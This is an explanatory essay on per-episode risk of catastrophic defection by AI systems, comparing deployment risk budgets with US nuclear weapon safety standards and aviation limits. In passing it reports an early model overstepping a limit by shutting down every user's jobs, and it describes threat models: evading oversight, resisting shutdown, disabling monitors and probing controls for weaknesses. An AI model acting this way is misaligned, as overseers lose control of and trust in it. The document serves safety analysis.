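# Deploying AI systems that have a small chance of catastrophic defection in each episode

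## Defining catastrophic defection and counting episodes

An AI system can behave well almost every time it runs and still have a tiny chance, on each run, of turning against the people it works for and doing irreversible harm. Whether people can safely deploy it depends on both that chance and how often the system runs. A system that fails on average once in a billion runs would fail about a thousand times in a trillion. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them started one conversation a day, that would add up to a trillion runs in under three years.

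These systems are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Companies also run them as agents that carry out long tasks by writing code, running commands and using other software. Developers train these models to be helpful and test them before release, but neither step can rule out a disastrous run.

### Episodes and defections

An episode is one self-contained run of an AI system, such as a conversation or an agent's task. The per-episode rate p is the chance that a given episode contains a catastrophic defection. The exposure N is the number of episodes run in a stated period.

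The boundary between episodes is partly a matter of convention. An agent may work for hours and start other agents to help it, which one person might count as one episode and another as a dozen. The choice doesn't matter as long as p and N use the same unit, but published figures often use different ones. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's tests and behaviour) gave some rates per interaction and others per transcript, per completion or per training episode. Suppose a completion is a single output and a task takes 200 of them. A rate of one in a million completions is then roughly one in 5,000 tasks, so multiplying the per-completion rate by the number of tasks would understate the risk 200-fold.

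A system defects when it acts against the people it works for, whatever the cause inside the model. This definition excludes honest mistakes, where the system tries to do its job and gets it wrong, and misuse, where it does what a malicious user asks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the same model, has nearly the same scope. It covers harmful actions whether or not the model intends the harm, and excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

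A practical reason to leave intent out of the definition is that an observer usually can't tell why a model did something destructive. The same act could come from training that accidentally rewarded it, from a habit picked up from the original training text, or from a model that hides its aims. Some cases are borderline. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job, the model shut down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic is fairly confident that in incidents like this the model was trying to finish the task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The incident still counts as a defection because the model overrode a limit that people had set, but it was far from catastrophic.

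### Two levels of catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not, though it is undesirable. Paul Christiano, who founded the center, had earlier used a similar crash, in which a self-driving car accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian, as an example of an event too bad to allow even once. The two definitions therefore set very different thresholds for what must never happen. A rate of catastrophic defection per episode means little until someone specifies the threshold, and it helps to specify two.

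The lower threshold marks a large but bounded disaster. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the largest AI models, provides a usable one: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires that the incident involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model. The first, expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, is mostly misuse. The other two are much closer to defection. One is conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The other is evading the control of the developer or user.

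SB 53's definition is an imperfect fit. It describes a risk, whereas counting requires an event. Its threshold is also a little wider than irreversible harm, because people can rebuild a billion dollars' worth of property. And because the threshold applies to single incidents, harm that builds up in small amounts over a million conversations would never cross it, however large the total. A per-episode rate doesn't measure that kind of harm either.

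The higher line marks an unrecoverable loss, in which people go extinct or permanently lose control of their AI systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause such a loss of control. They would first have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. If that judgement is right, p at this level is close to zero for now because current systems lack the ability to succeed, but it could rise as models improve.

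The two levels also require different ways of counting failures. After a bounded disaster, people can switch the system off, work out what happened and try again, so it makes sense to estimate an expected number of disasters. An unrecoverable loss can happen only once, so for a system that defects in one in a billion episodes, "a thousand failures in a trillion" means that the first failure comes, on average, around the billionth episode, after which people cannot recover and continue the count.

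### The chance of getting through

If every episode has the same rate p and failures are independent of one another, the chance that N episodes pass without a catastrophic defection is

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN)

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. It depends only on pN, the expected number of failures, which is the same for a rate of one in a million over a thousand episodes as for a rate of one in a billion over a million episodes.

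| pN | Chance of no failure | Chance of at least one | Episodes needed if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 100 million |
| 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1 billion |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 10 billion |

While pN is small, the chance of at least one failure is almost equal to pN, so running ten times as many episodes makes the risk about ten times as high. Once pN reaches about 1, at least one failure is more likely than not. For the trillion episodes in the opening example, pN is 1,000 and the chance of no failure is about 1 in 10^434. The formula makes the strong assumption that episodes fail independently. Copies of one model can fail together for a shared reason, and the formula then needs correcting.

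The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It is useful because people experience risk by the month or the year. For constant p, it is close to p times the number of episodes per unit of time. For example, if p is one in a trillion and there are a billion episodes a day, the hazard rate is 0.001 per day, the average wait for a failure is 1,000 days, and the chance of a year without a failure is about 69%.

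A year without a catastrophic defection may give people reason to think p is smaller than they feared, but it does not lower the hazard rate. If p is one in a trillion and use stays constant, day 366 is as dangerous as day one. If use grows, later days are more dangerous, and p has to halve each time the number of daily episodes doubles to keep the hazard rate the same.

With a constant hazard, the chance of never having a failure shrinks towards zero over time. At an illustrative 0.1 per year, it is about 14% after twenty years. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1 per year and a new system halves it every year, the yearly hazards add up to only 0.2 over all future time, and the chance of never having a failure is about 82%.

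### Four factors inside p

A catastrophic defection needs several things to happen in the same episode, and p is the product of their chances:

p = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given an opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(irreversible harm, given success)

An opportunity is a situation in which the system could do catastrophic harm if it tried, for example because it holds the passwords to something important. The chance that the system attempts harm, given an opportunity, is a conditional rate, and training mostly affects this factor. Monitoring and security affect whether an attempt succeeds, while backups and other means of recovery affect whether the harm is irreversible. Anthropic uses a coarser version of this split in its assessment of Mythos Preview. It notes that a model must attempt a harmful action and the action must succeed, and it estimates the two separately.

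Multiplying the factors gives the right probability only if each one is conditional on those before it. Suppose a system attempts defection in one of every thousand opportunities, and an attempt could succeed in one of every hundred. If the system attempts at random, one in a hundred attempts succeeds. If it attempts only when it can succeed, every attempt succeeds, and multiplying the two averages underestimates the rate of successful defection by a factor of a hundred. Anthropic's report describes a related worry, that a context which reliably brings out a rare misaligned action might also happen to offer a good opportunity for a damaging one. Anthropic expects such coincidences to be "rare, but possible".

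The split also explains how a more capable model can be more dangerous while it defects less. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Older model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, per episode | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempt, given an opportunity | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Success, given an attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Irreversible harm, given success | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
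| Attempts per episode | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| p | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

Over ten billion episodes, the older model makes about a thousand attempts and the newer one about a hundred. But the newer model's p is a hundred times higher, which raises the chance of at least one catastrophe over those episodes from 1% to 63%. Most people would compare the models by counting attempts, and would conclude that the newer one is ten times better behaved.

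Anthropic described something like this in the Mythos Preview system card. It said the model was the best-aligned it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs in more remote places. A capable model can do more harm when it acts badly. It also tends to choose methods that users find harder to follow, and users give it more autonomy and watch it less. In the formula, more autonomy raises the chance of an opportunity, and weaker oversight raises the chance of success.

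Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is a developer's judgement of its own product, and Anthropic gave no number for p. In a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reported more uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Learning with catastrophes

Good average behaviour is enough in what Christiano calls low-stakes situations, where no small number of decisions matters much. In those situations, developers can let a system make mistakes, collect the new data and retrain it before the damage adds up. Catastrophic defection is not low-stakes, because one episode does the damage before developers can retrain the system.

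Such an episode also has almost no effect on ordinary training. If every episode earns a reward between 0 and 1, a disaster once in a billion episodes lowers the average reward by at most one billionth. A developer who picks the model with the highest average would therefore choose one that occasionally causes a disaster over a safe one, if it were very slightly more useful the rest of the time.

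Christiano's 2016 framework, learning with catastrophes, treats catastrophe separately from reward. An agent goes through a sequence of episodes, each of which produces a reward and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. The framework assumes an oracle that can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, including transcripts of episodes that never took place. Developers can consult the oracle freely during training, but the agent cannot consult it during a real episode. If even one transcript in real use is catastrophic, the whole method has failed. The framework describes a training method by two numbers, the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if there is none. The aim is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

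A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people had a right to expect it to cope. The framework needs this restriction because it assumes that some policies avoid catastrophe in every possible environment. If the oracle judged by outcomes alone, no policy could do that, since in some possible environments disaster happens whatever the agent chooses. Requiring that no episode be catastrophic therefore means that the agent must avoid catastrophically bad decisions in every situation it might plausibly meet, not just in those it has met so far.

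With unlimited calls to the oracle, developers could search every possible environment before each real episode for one in which the agent would produce a catastrophic transcript, train the agent against that transcript with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds nothing. This procedure works, and for a competent learner it provably ends, but the search is exponentially large. The usual substitute is adversarial training, in which a second system or a team of people looks for situations that make the agent fail. It protects only to the extent that they can find the situations the agent will later face. The oracle is also hard to build, because a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human judge. Christiano proposes a judge made up of people and AI systems who together are more competent than the system in training, which is a strong assumption.

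The Alignment Research Center notes that a system usually spends far more time in deployment than in training. Even if the system cannot tell the two apart, a constant chance of catastrophe per episode can therefore be low enough to stay hidden throughout training and high enough to make a catastrophe likely in deployment. At a rate of one in a billion, ten million training episodes have a 1% chance of containing a failure, while ten billion deployed episodes are almost certain to contain one.

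Taken strictly, the requirement rules out any system with a nonzero p. *Online Learning 2*, a formal follow-up, loosens it. Each available policy has a reward and a catastrophic risk, which are combined into one payoff with a risk tolerance that can be very small. This version is closer to the choice developers face, since nobody has shown that p is zero for any language model in use.

The case for running such a system is that it may help people build a successor with a lower rate of catastrophic defection. If the hazard rate is h and the successor takes time T to arrive, the chance of reaching it without a catastrophe is about exp(−hT). Over five years, that chance is 95% at an illustrative hazard rate of 0.01 per year and 8% at 0.5 per year.

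## What nuclear weapon safety standards demand and how they are met

Since 1968 the United States has had a numerical limit on the chance that one of its nuclear weapons explodes by accident. For the next two decades it kept many weapons that did not meet that limit, partly because it expected to replace them with better ones. Developers who run a risky AI system while they work on a safer successor make a similar choice.

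American officials use the term "nuclear surety" for the combined safety, security and use control of nuclear weapons. Its numerical limits apply to accidents such as crashes and fires. Deliberate misuse of a weapon is a closer parallel to an AI's defection, and the methods for dealing with people who might attempt it are quite different from those for accidents.

### The accidents that led to a standard

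The first atomic bombs were hard to set off by accident because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material inside. These were quicker to use, but they relied on switches to keep a crash from causing a nuclear explosion. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains why the switches were a weak defence. Many moved to the armed position on an ordinary 28-volt signal from the aircraft, which a short circuit in a wreck could also supply. Others responded to acceleration or air pressure, and reacted the same way whether a bomb was dropped on purpose or fell out of a broken aircraft.

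In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One came down by parachute with little damage and the other broke apart on the ground. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and safety systems of American nuclear weapons, later concluded that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. By his account, a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. On other flights, shorted wires or human error had left this kind of switch enabled on the bombs being carried.

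Five years later a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The next day the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

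*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if each accident had carried a one-in-twenty chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 19% chance that none of the 32 caused one. Some of the early accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the nuclear material was not in the bomb. Military spokesmen nevertheless told the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was essentially impossible.

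### The Walske criteria

An earlier Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, as Weaver recounts, people also disagreed about whether such a limit applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, and to a year or a lifetime. Some agencies calculated the chance of an explosion given that an accident had happened, while others also factored in the chance of the accident.

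Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic weapons, set safety limits for nuclear weapons in 1968. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces those limits with their units.

| Situation | Event to prevent | Maximum chance | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | Premature nuclear detonation | One in a billion | Per weapon lifetime |
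| Abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire | Premature nuclear detonation | One in a million | Per weapon, per accident or exposure |
| High explosive detonates at any one point | Nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | One in a million | Per such detonation |

The requirement in the last row is called one-point safety. A nuclear weapon detonates a shell of high explosive to squeeze its nuclear core evenly, but a crash or a bullet is likely to set the explosive off at a single point. Walske required that the weapon's nuclear design itself prevent a significant nuclear yield in that case, without relying on an added safety device. The limit is a nuclear yield equivalent to four pounds (less than two kilograms) of TNT. Some popular articles mistakenly give the limit in kilotons, which is about two million times too large.

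All three limits are still in force, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The two limits on premature detonation apply until a crew sends the signals that prepare the weapon for use, and looser limits apply after that. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) allows a one-in-10,000 chance that a warhead detonates early between launch and the final arming signal.

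The one-in-a-million limit for accidents is a conditional rate. It caps the chance of a nuclear detonation once an accident has happened, but does not limit how often accidents happen. The United States could therefore lower the total risk without changing any weapon by flying fewer of them, and it did so when it ended the airborne patrols.

The limit is strict mainly because accidents are few. If each of the 32 accidents had involved one weapon that exactly met the limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion in any of them would have been about 1 in 31,000. The same limit applied to each episode would be far too loose for an AI system that runs a billion episodes a day.

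### Why no test could confirm the numbers

A weapon that exactly met the accident limit would fail once in a million accidents on average, so testing this directly would mean destroying millions of weapons. Even those tests wouldn't show whether the weapon meets the limit, because nobody can list all the crashes and fires it might be in. Donnell adds that the facilities to reproduce the specified conditions often don't exist.

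Before the 1970s, engineers dealt with this by calculation. They drew fault trees, which are diagrams of how combinations of component failures could lead to an accident, and multiplied probabilities along the branches. William Stevens, who ran nuclear safety work at Sandia, was unimpressed by these analyses. He recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that some claimed overall probabilities such as one in 100 billion, although no accident data existed to support them.

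Stevens's department tried to find out how hard an honest calculation would be. To avoid handling secret designs, the staff used the wiring diagram of an imaginary electric stove, with switches like those in early nuclear weapons. A program that searched for every way the circuit could fail unsafely found far too many paths to analyse, even on Sandia's fastest scientific computer.

Laboratory tests then showed that the calculations started from false assumptions. Engineers had assumed that heat would make soldered joints separate and that a short circuit would disable a weapon. But when Sandia heated circuit boards sealed in plastic, the plastic charred and began to conduct, connecting circuits that were meant to be isolated. One of the boards came from a weapon called Walleye that had just gone into production. Sandia's managers had production stopped, recalled the five or so finished units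 and added fuses to them. The safety staff also filled a room with burned circuit boards to show to managers and visiting officials.

Better computers later revealed risks in the nuclear design itself, too. Until the late 1980s, calculations of how an accidental explosion might develop used two dimensions. Three-dimensional calculations showed that some earlier results had been misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. The House Armed Services Committee's expert panel concluded that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that weapons met limits of one in a million or one in a billion.

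### Arguing from physics

Stevens's colleagues at Sandia stopped asking how a weapon would behave in a fire, because that depended on the fire, and asked instead how to build one that would behave predictably in any fire. They had the central idea by mid-1969. The first weapon to use the resulting design, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, entered the stockpile in 1977.

Designers aim for what Sandia calls assured safety. Donnell defines this to mean that the design must keep dangerous energy away from the parts needed for a nuclear explosion until the weapon has become permanently unable to explode. Designers use three principles to achieve this.

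Isolation means enclosing those parts in a barrier that blocks electrical energy, including lightning and power from the aircraft. The space inside is called the exclusion region.

The weapon still has to work when the president orders its use, so the barrier needs openings for power. Each opening has a strong link, a tough switch that lets power through only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses. Under a principle called incompatibility, designers choose patterns that lightning, static electricity or a damaged cable is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks the switch in the safe position. A modern weapon has two strong links. One needs a pattern that the weapon does not store and a person must enter. The other needs a pattern that the weapon supplies only after it senses the right kind of flight.

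No barrier survives every fire, so designers add inoperability. They make one of the parts needed for an explosion, such as a capacitor, fragile. This part, called the weak link, permanently stops working at a temperature well below the one at which the barrier or the strong links would fail. Designers try to put the weak link beside the strong links so that they heat up together, and may add other weak links that break when something crushes the weapon.

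Suppose burning jet fuel surrounds a bomb. At first the barrier and strong links hold, and stray current from damaged wiring can't reach the detonators. As the bomb heats up, the weak link fails, and the bomb can no longer produce a nuclear explosion, even if the barrier later melts and lets current in. The designers need to know that the weak link fails before the protection around it does, which depends on melting points and other properties they can measure. They can establish this without knowing how hot a fire will get or what a crash will break.

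The remaining step is to get from this design to a number. The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported that tests and analysis over a very broad range of accidents supported crediting a single strong link with a failure rate better than one in a thousand. For two strong links,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If two subsystems each have a one in a thousand chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Adding a third independent subsystem of the same quality reduces the chance that all of them fail to one in a billion. Donnell says a weapon needs at least three safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones.

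Engineers can gather direct evidence that a single link's failure probability is one in a thousand. They can't do the same for the combined figure of one in a million, which assumes that the two links fail independently. If a single cause could defeat both, the real probability would be much higher. Weaver acknowledges that independence gets harder to achieve as designs become more complex. To support the assumption, designers give the links different patterns and triggers, and independent reviewers look for causes of failure the links might share.

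Critics of nuclear safety claims have often questioned the confidence placed in the numbers. Before the redesign, many people in the weapons programme believed that careful design and strict procedures were enough to keep a complex and dangerous system safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined that belief in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Weaver cites when describing the period's overconfidence. Weaver also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's comment on the Challenger space shuttle that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

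These criticisms apply most strongly to the older weapons, for which a clean record was the main evidence of safety. The newer design is supported by a better argument, and most participants in a 2012 workshop on American nuclear weapons, held by two scientific organisations, were not very worried about warhead safety. However, the argument supports the claim that the new design is much safer than the old one more strongly than it supports a failure rate of one in a million rather than, say, one in 50,000.

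### Guarding against deliberate misuse

Walske's limits on premature detonation cover malfunctions of a weapon's own components, but not a person setting one off on purpose. The U.S. Department of Defense addresses deliberate acts by requiring "positive measures" to prevent unauthorised arming or launch, but it sets no maximum probability. The Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, had a similar rule in 1990 and explained that "prevent" meant making the event as unlikely as possible, without absolute assurance that it wouldn't happen. So the part of nuclear surety most like the problem of AI defection never had a one-in-a-million standard.

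The best-known measure is the two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be certified as reliable and able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. Coded locks, called permissive action links, block arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Some weapons also have systems that destroy critical parts if anyone tampers with the weapon.

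These measures do not depend on any particular person being trustworthy. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) reports that four officers in two control centres had to decide to launch a land-based missile, and any other centre in the squadron could send a command to stop it. Submarines were less well protected because their missiles had no coded locks, so a captain and several officers acting together could physically launch them without an order. The U.S. Department of Defense says that submarine crews now need a code sent from outside, as do the crews of land-based missiles and heavy bombers.

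The armed forces also screen everyone who handles nuclear weapons and remove those who prove unsuitable. These are some of the official figures that Abrams collected for 1975 to 1990.

| Year | People in the screening programme | Removed that year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1988 | 82,736 | 2,294 | 2.8% |
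| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the sixteen years the programme removed people about 66,000 times. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals, and alcohol abuse for 11%. Most of the rest were for mental or physical traits, convictions, poor attitude or negligence. Abrams thinks the removal rate fell mainly because the military brought in drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy in 1981.

The figures show that about one certified person in 30 was found unfit for the job each year, a far higher failure rate than the standards allow for a switch. Abrams infers from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The data don't quite show that, because someone the programme removes for a poor attitude may not be unstable, and each removal is also a case in which the screening worked, though late. The figures also don't measure how many people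 would ever try to misuse a weapon.

Screening also missed people. At the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, a certified guard shot himself in January 1989. That July, a certified technician who helped carry out missile launch orders murdered an elderly couple. In January 1990, according to the official account, another such technician killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, then himself. Recent reviews had found no reason to remove any of them. The navy later learned that people knew the last man drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

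The two-person rule limits the damage from such failures because one dangerous person still needs a second person's cooperation. It protects much less against a crew that agrees to act together, or against something that affects everyone's judgement at once.

### Two decades below the standard

Engineers had a way to meet the Walske criteria by the early 1970s, but fitting it to the weapons took far longer. In 1990, an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell carried out a review for the House Armed Services Committee. The panel found that only 52% of American nuclear weapons had the modern detonation safety system at the start of that year. The rest still did not meet the criteria Walske had set 22 years earlier. Only a quarter of all the weapons had insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident and so makes a crash less likely to scatter plutonium.

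Cost and the military's priorities both contributed to the delay. During the Cold War the armed forces put range and explosive power first, and worried that any extra safety device might stop a weapon from working when they needed it. The Drell panel also found that officials kept many older weapons as they were because they expected safer ones to replace them.

The clearest case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while waiting on runways, ready to take off. Its warhead, the W69, lacked the modern safety system. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might have scattered plutonium or caused a nuclear explosion. People had been raising these concerns since 1974. In 1988 a review panel chaired by Gordon Moe warned that the potential for a nuclear weapon accident would stay "unacceptably high" until the government dealt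 with the known problems.

*Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the president from the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy, described the missile as a concern to both departments and gave a schedule of 1993 to 1998 for replacing it, but the missile stayed on alert in the meantime.

For other weapons, the departments reduced the danger while they waited. They barred unmodified B28 bombs from runway alert and from exercises that rehearsed readying the force for war. They gave the B53, a large, old bomb, a partial upgrade with one strong link. At the Drell panel's rate of one in a thousand per link, a single strong link would provide about a thousandth of the protection that the criteria require. The army put some nuclear artillery shells in accident-resistant containers for helicopter flights. But in 1988 the military flew about 1,000 weapons with the more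 sensitive explosive around the United States, even though Department of Energy studies put the chance of scattering plutonium about a hundred times lower in a road or rail accident than in an air crash.

In May 1990 government scientists unanimously told Congress that the SRAM-A should come off alert bombers. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that their testimony seemed to catch both departments by surprise. In June, after sixteen years of internal warnings but only weeks after the public testimony, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert. This step did not depend on a replacement. The Drell panel thought it wasn't enough, because the missiles remained in reserve and bombers might carry them again in a crisis, when people would be under the most stress.

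The panel found a similar trade-off in some newer weapons. In 1983 officials chose the more sensitive explosive for the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. The safer explosive is heavier, so using it would have meant cutting the missile's range by perhaps 10%, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or making each warhead somewhat less powerful. The safety gain seemed negligible at the time, but by 1990 experts were less sure, and the panel called for a review of whether to redesign the missile.

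The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that most of the panel's concerns had gone away by the mid-1990s, largely because the United States had retired the weapons. No weapon had exploded in the meantime, but that doesn't show that waiting was a good decision, since a weapon with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding in an accident would very probably not have exploded in that period either. The House Armed Services Committee noted that no accident had scattered plutonium since the airborne patrols ended in 1968. Reducing the weapons' exposure to accidents probably improved safety more in those years than slowly replacing them did.

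### How far the analogy reaches

The physical argument that a nuclear weapon is safe depends on features that a neural network mostly lacks. For example, a weapon sits idle for nearly its whole life, so designers can make "off" the normal state and require a rare signal to change it. By contrast, an AI system does useful work in every episode, through the same outputs it would use to do harm. An agent that can repair a company's servers can also wipe them. A barrier would have to distinguish harmful commands from useful ones, which is much harder than blocking electricity.

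A nuclear weapon can't detonate unless certain parts work, so engineers can pick one and make sure it fails early. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Nobody has found a component that a model needs in order to defect but not in order to help, so there is no obvious weak link. Models also have nothing like a melting point, a measured property that predicts how they will behave in untested conditions. Developers are more like Sandia's engineers before the circuit boards burned, with expectations about unfamiliar conditions that may turn out to be wrong.

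The greatest difference is that a strong link has to resist signals that arise by chance, such as those from lightning, while an AI model can deliberately try to get past a control. Engineers can estimate how often chance would produce the right pattern. But a model can look for a control's weaknesses and try again, and a more capable model will find more of them. A password or monitoring system that would stop 999 out of 1,000 random errors may stop far fewer deliberate attempts. Nuclear security, which does face intelligent opponents, relies on guards, barriers and mock attacks, and the U.S. Department of Defense publishes no one-in-a-million limit for it.

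Developers can apply some of this design to the model's surroundings. They can keep the passwords for irreversible actions out of the model's reach until a person supplies them, just as a weapon does not store its unlock code. They can require two people to approve such actions. They can also copy the weak link by making an agent's access to outside systems depend on the monitoring software, so that an agent that disables its monitor also loses that access. None of this requires knowing what goes on inside the model. Of the four factors in p, these measures lower the chances of an opportunity and of success, but do not change the chance of an attempt.

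These protections work only while dangerous actions are rare enough for people to handle separately. A company that gives an agent standing control of its systems, so nobody has to approve each step, has removed the strong links. The two-person rule also needs two different judges. If two copies of one model check each other's work, the same misleading input may fool both.

The Drell panel advised that, in disputes over a weapon's safety, those who want to field it should have to show that it is safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger should not be enough. This advice applies to AI with little change. Developers of language models mostly have the weaker kind of evidence, from tests that found few serious failures. Under the panel's rule, they would also need an argument for why the failures they haven't seen are rare.

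## Setting a tolerable failure rate per episode

Before developers can argue that an AI system fails rarely enough, someone has to decide what failure rate is tolerable. Engineers in several other fields set a total acceptable risk and divide it among the units of use. The same method works for AI episodes, but there are so many that the acceptable risk for each one is extremely small.

### Dividing a risk budget

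The risk budget B is the total chance of catastrophe that people will accept over some period, and N is the number of episodes they expect to run in it. The highest tolerable rate per episode is

p = B / N

The limit B / N is a slight simplification. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − exp(−pN), so the exact limit is −ln(1 − B) / N, but for a budget of 1% the two limits differ by only half a percent.

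If people accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year and run a trillion episodes a year, each episode can carry a chance of at most one in 10^18, or one in a billion billion. Both inputs are illustrative, though people already run close to a trillion episodes a year.

The limit on total risk has to cover a period of time rather than a single model. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that anyone who accepts a 2% chance that one new model destroys the world would presumably accept it again for the next model, and for each competitor's. If the risks are independent, 35 such releases bring the total risk above 50%.

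The risk budget also has to cover every developer and every cause. Ten companies that each use up a one-in-a-million budget create a total risk of about one in 100,000. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that a limit on a narrow kind of risk should be stricter than a limit on a broad one, and cite American rocket launches as an example. Regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, but later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. The budget for catastrophic defection is likewise only part of the budget for AI catastrophes, which also has to cover misuse and honest mistakes.

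### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aircraft designers work to a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic system failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the history of this number.

In the 1960s British regulators had to decide what to require of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that problems with aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that such problems should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

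10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The 10% and the hundred were rough guesses. The one-in-a-million figure was the accident rate at the time, not a judgement about what passengers ought to accept. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

The FAA doesn't rely on probability limits alone. Under the design philosophy behind them, no single failure may foreseeably lead to a catastrophe, however improbable. And if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA just by calculating a probability below one in a billion. That figure applies only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, using data on how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often a language model attempts a catastrophic act.

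Another rule covers catastrophes that require two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The hidden failure must have at most a one in 1,000 chance of being present, and the other must happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Designers therefore can't meet the overall limit by making one layer of protection nearly perfect and neglecting the other. AI developers could adopt a similar rule for monitoring systems that might fail unnoticed.

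Aviation's limit also relies on the world being able to survive an accident and learn from it. If aircraft flew 50 million hours a year, one severe accident per ten million hours would mean five a year. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. Still, no regulator could calculate a yearly number of accidents for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Limits in other fields

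Most other limits use different units, so the numbers are hard to compare directly.

| Field | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear reactors | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million | Reactor-year |
| British nuclear plants, upper limit | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year |
| British nuclear plants, "broadly acceptable" | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million | Plant-year |
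| NASA | Death of the crew | 1 in 270 | Mission |
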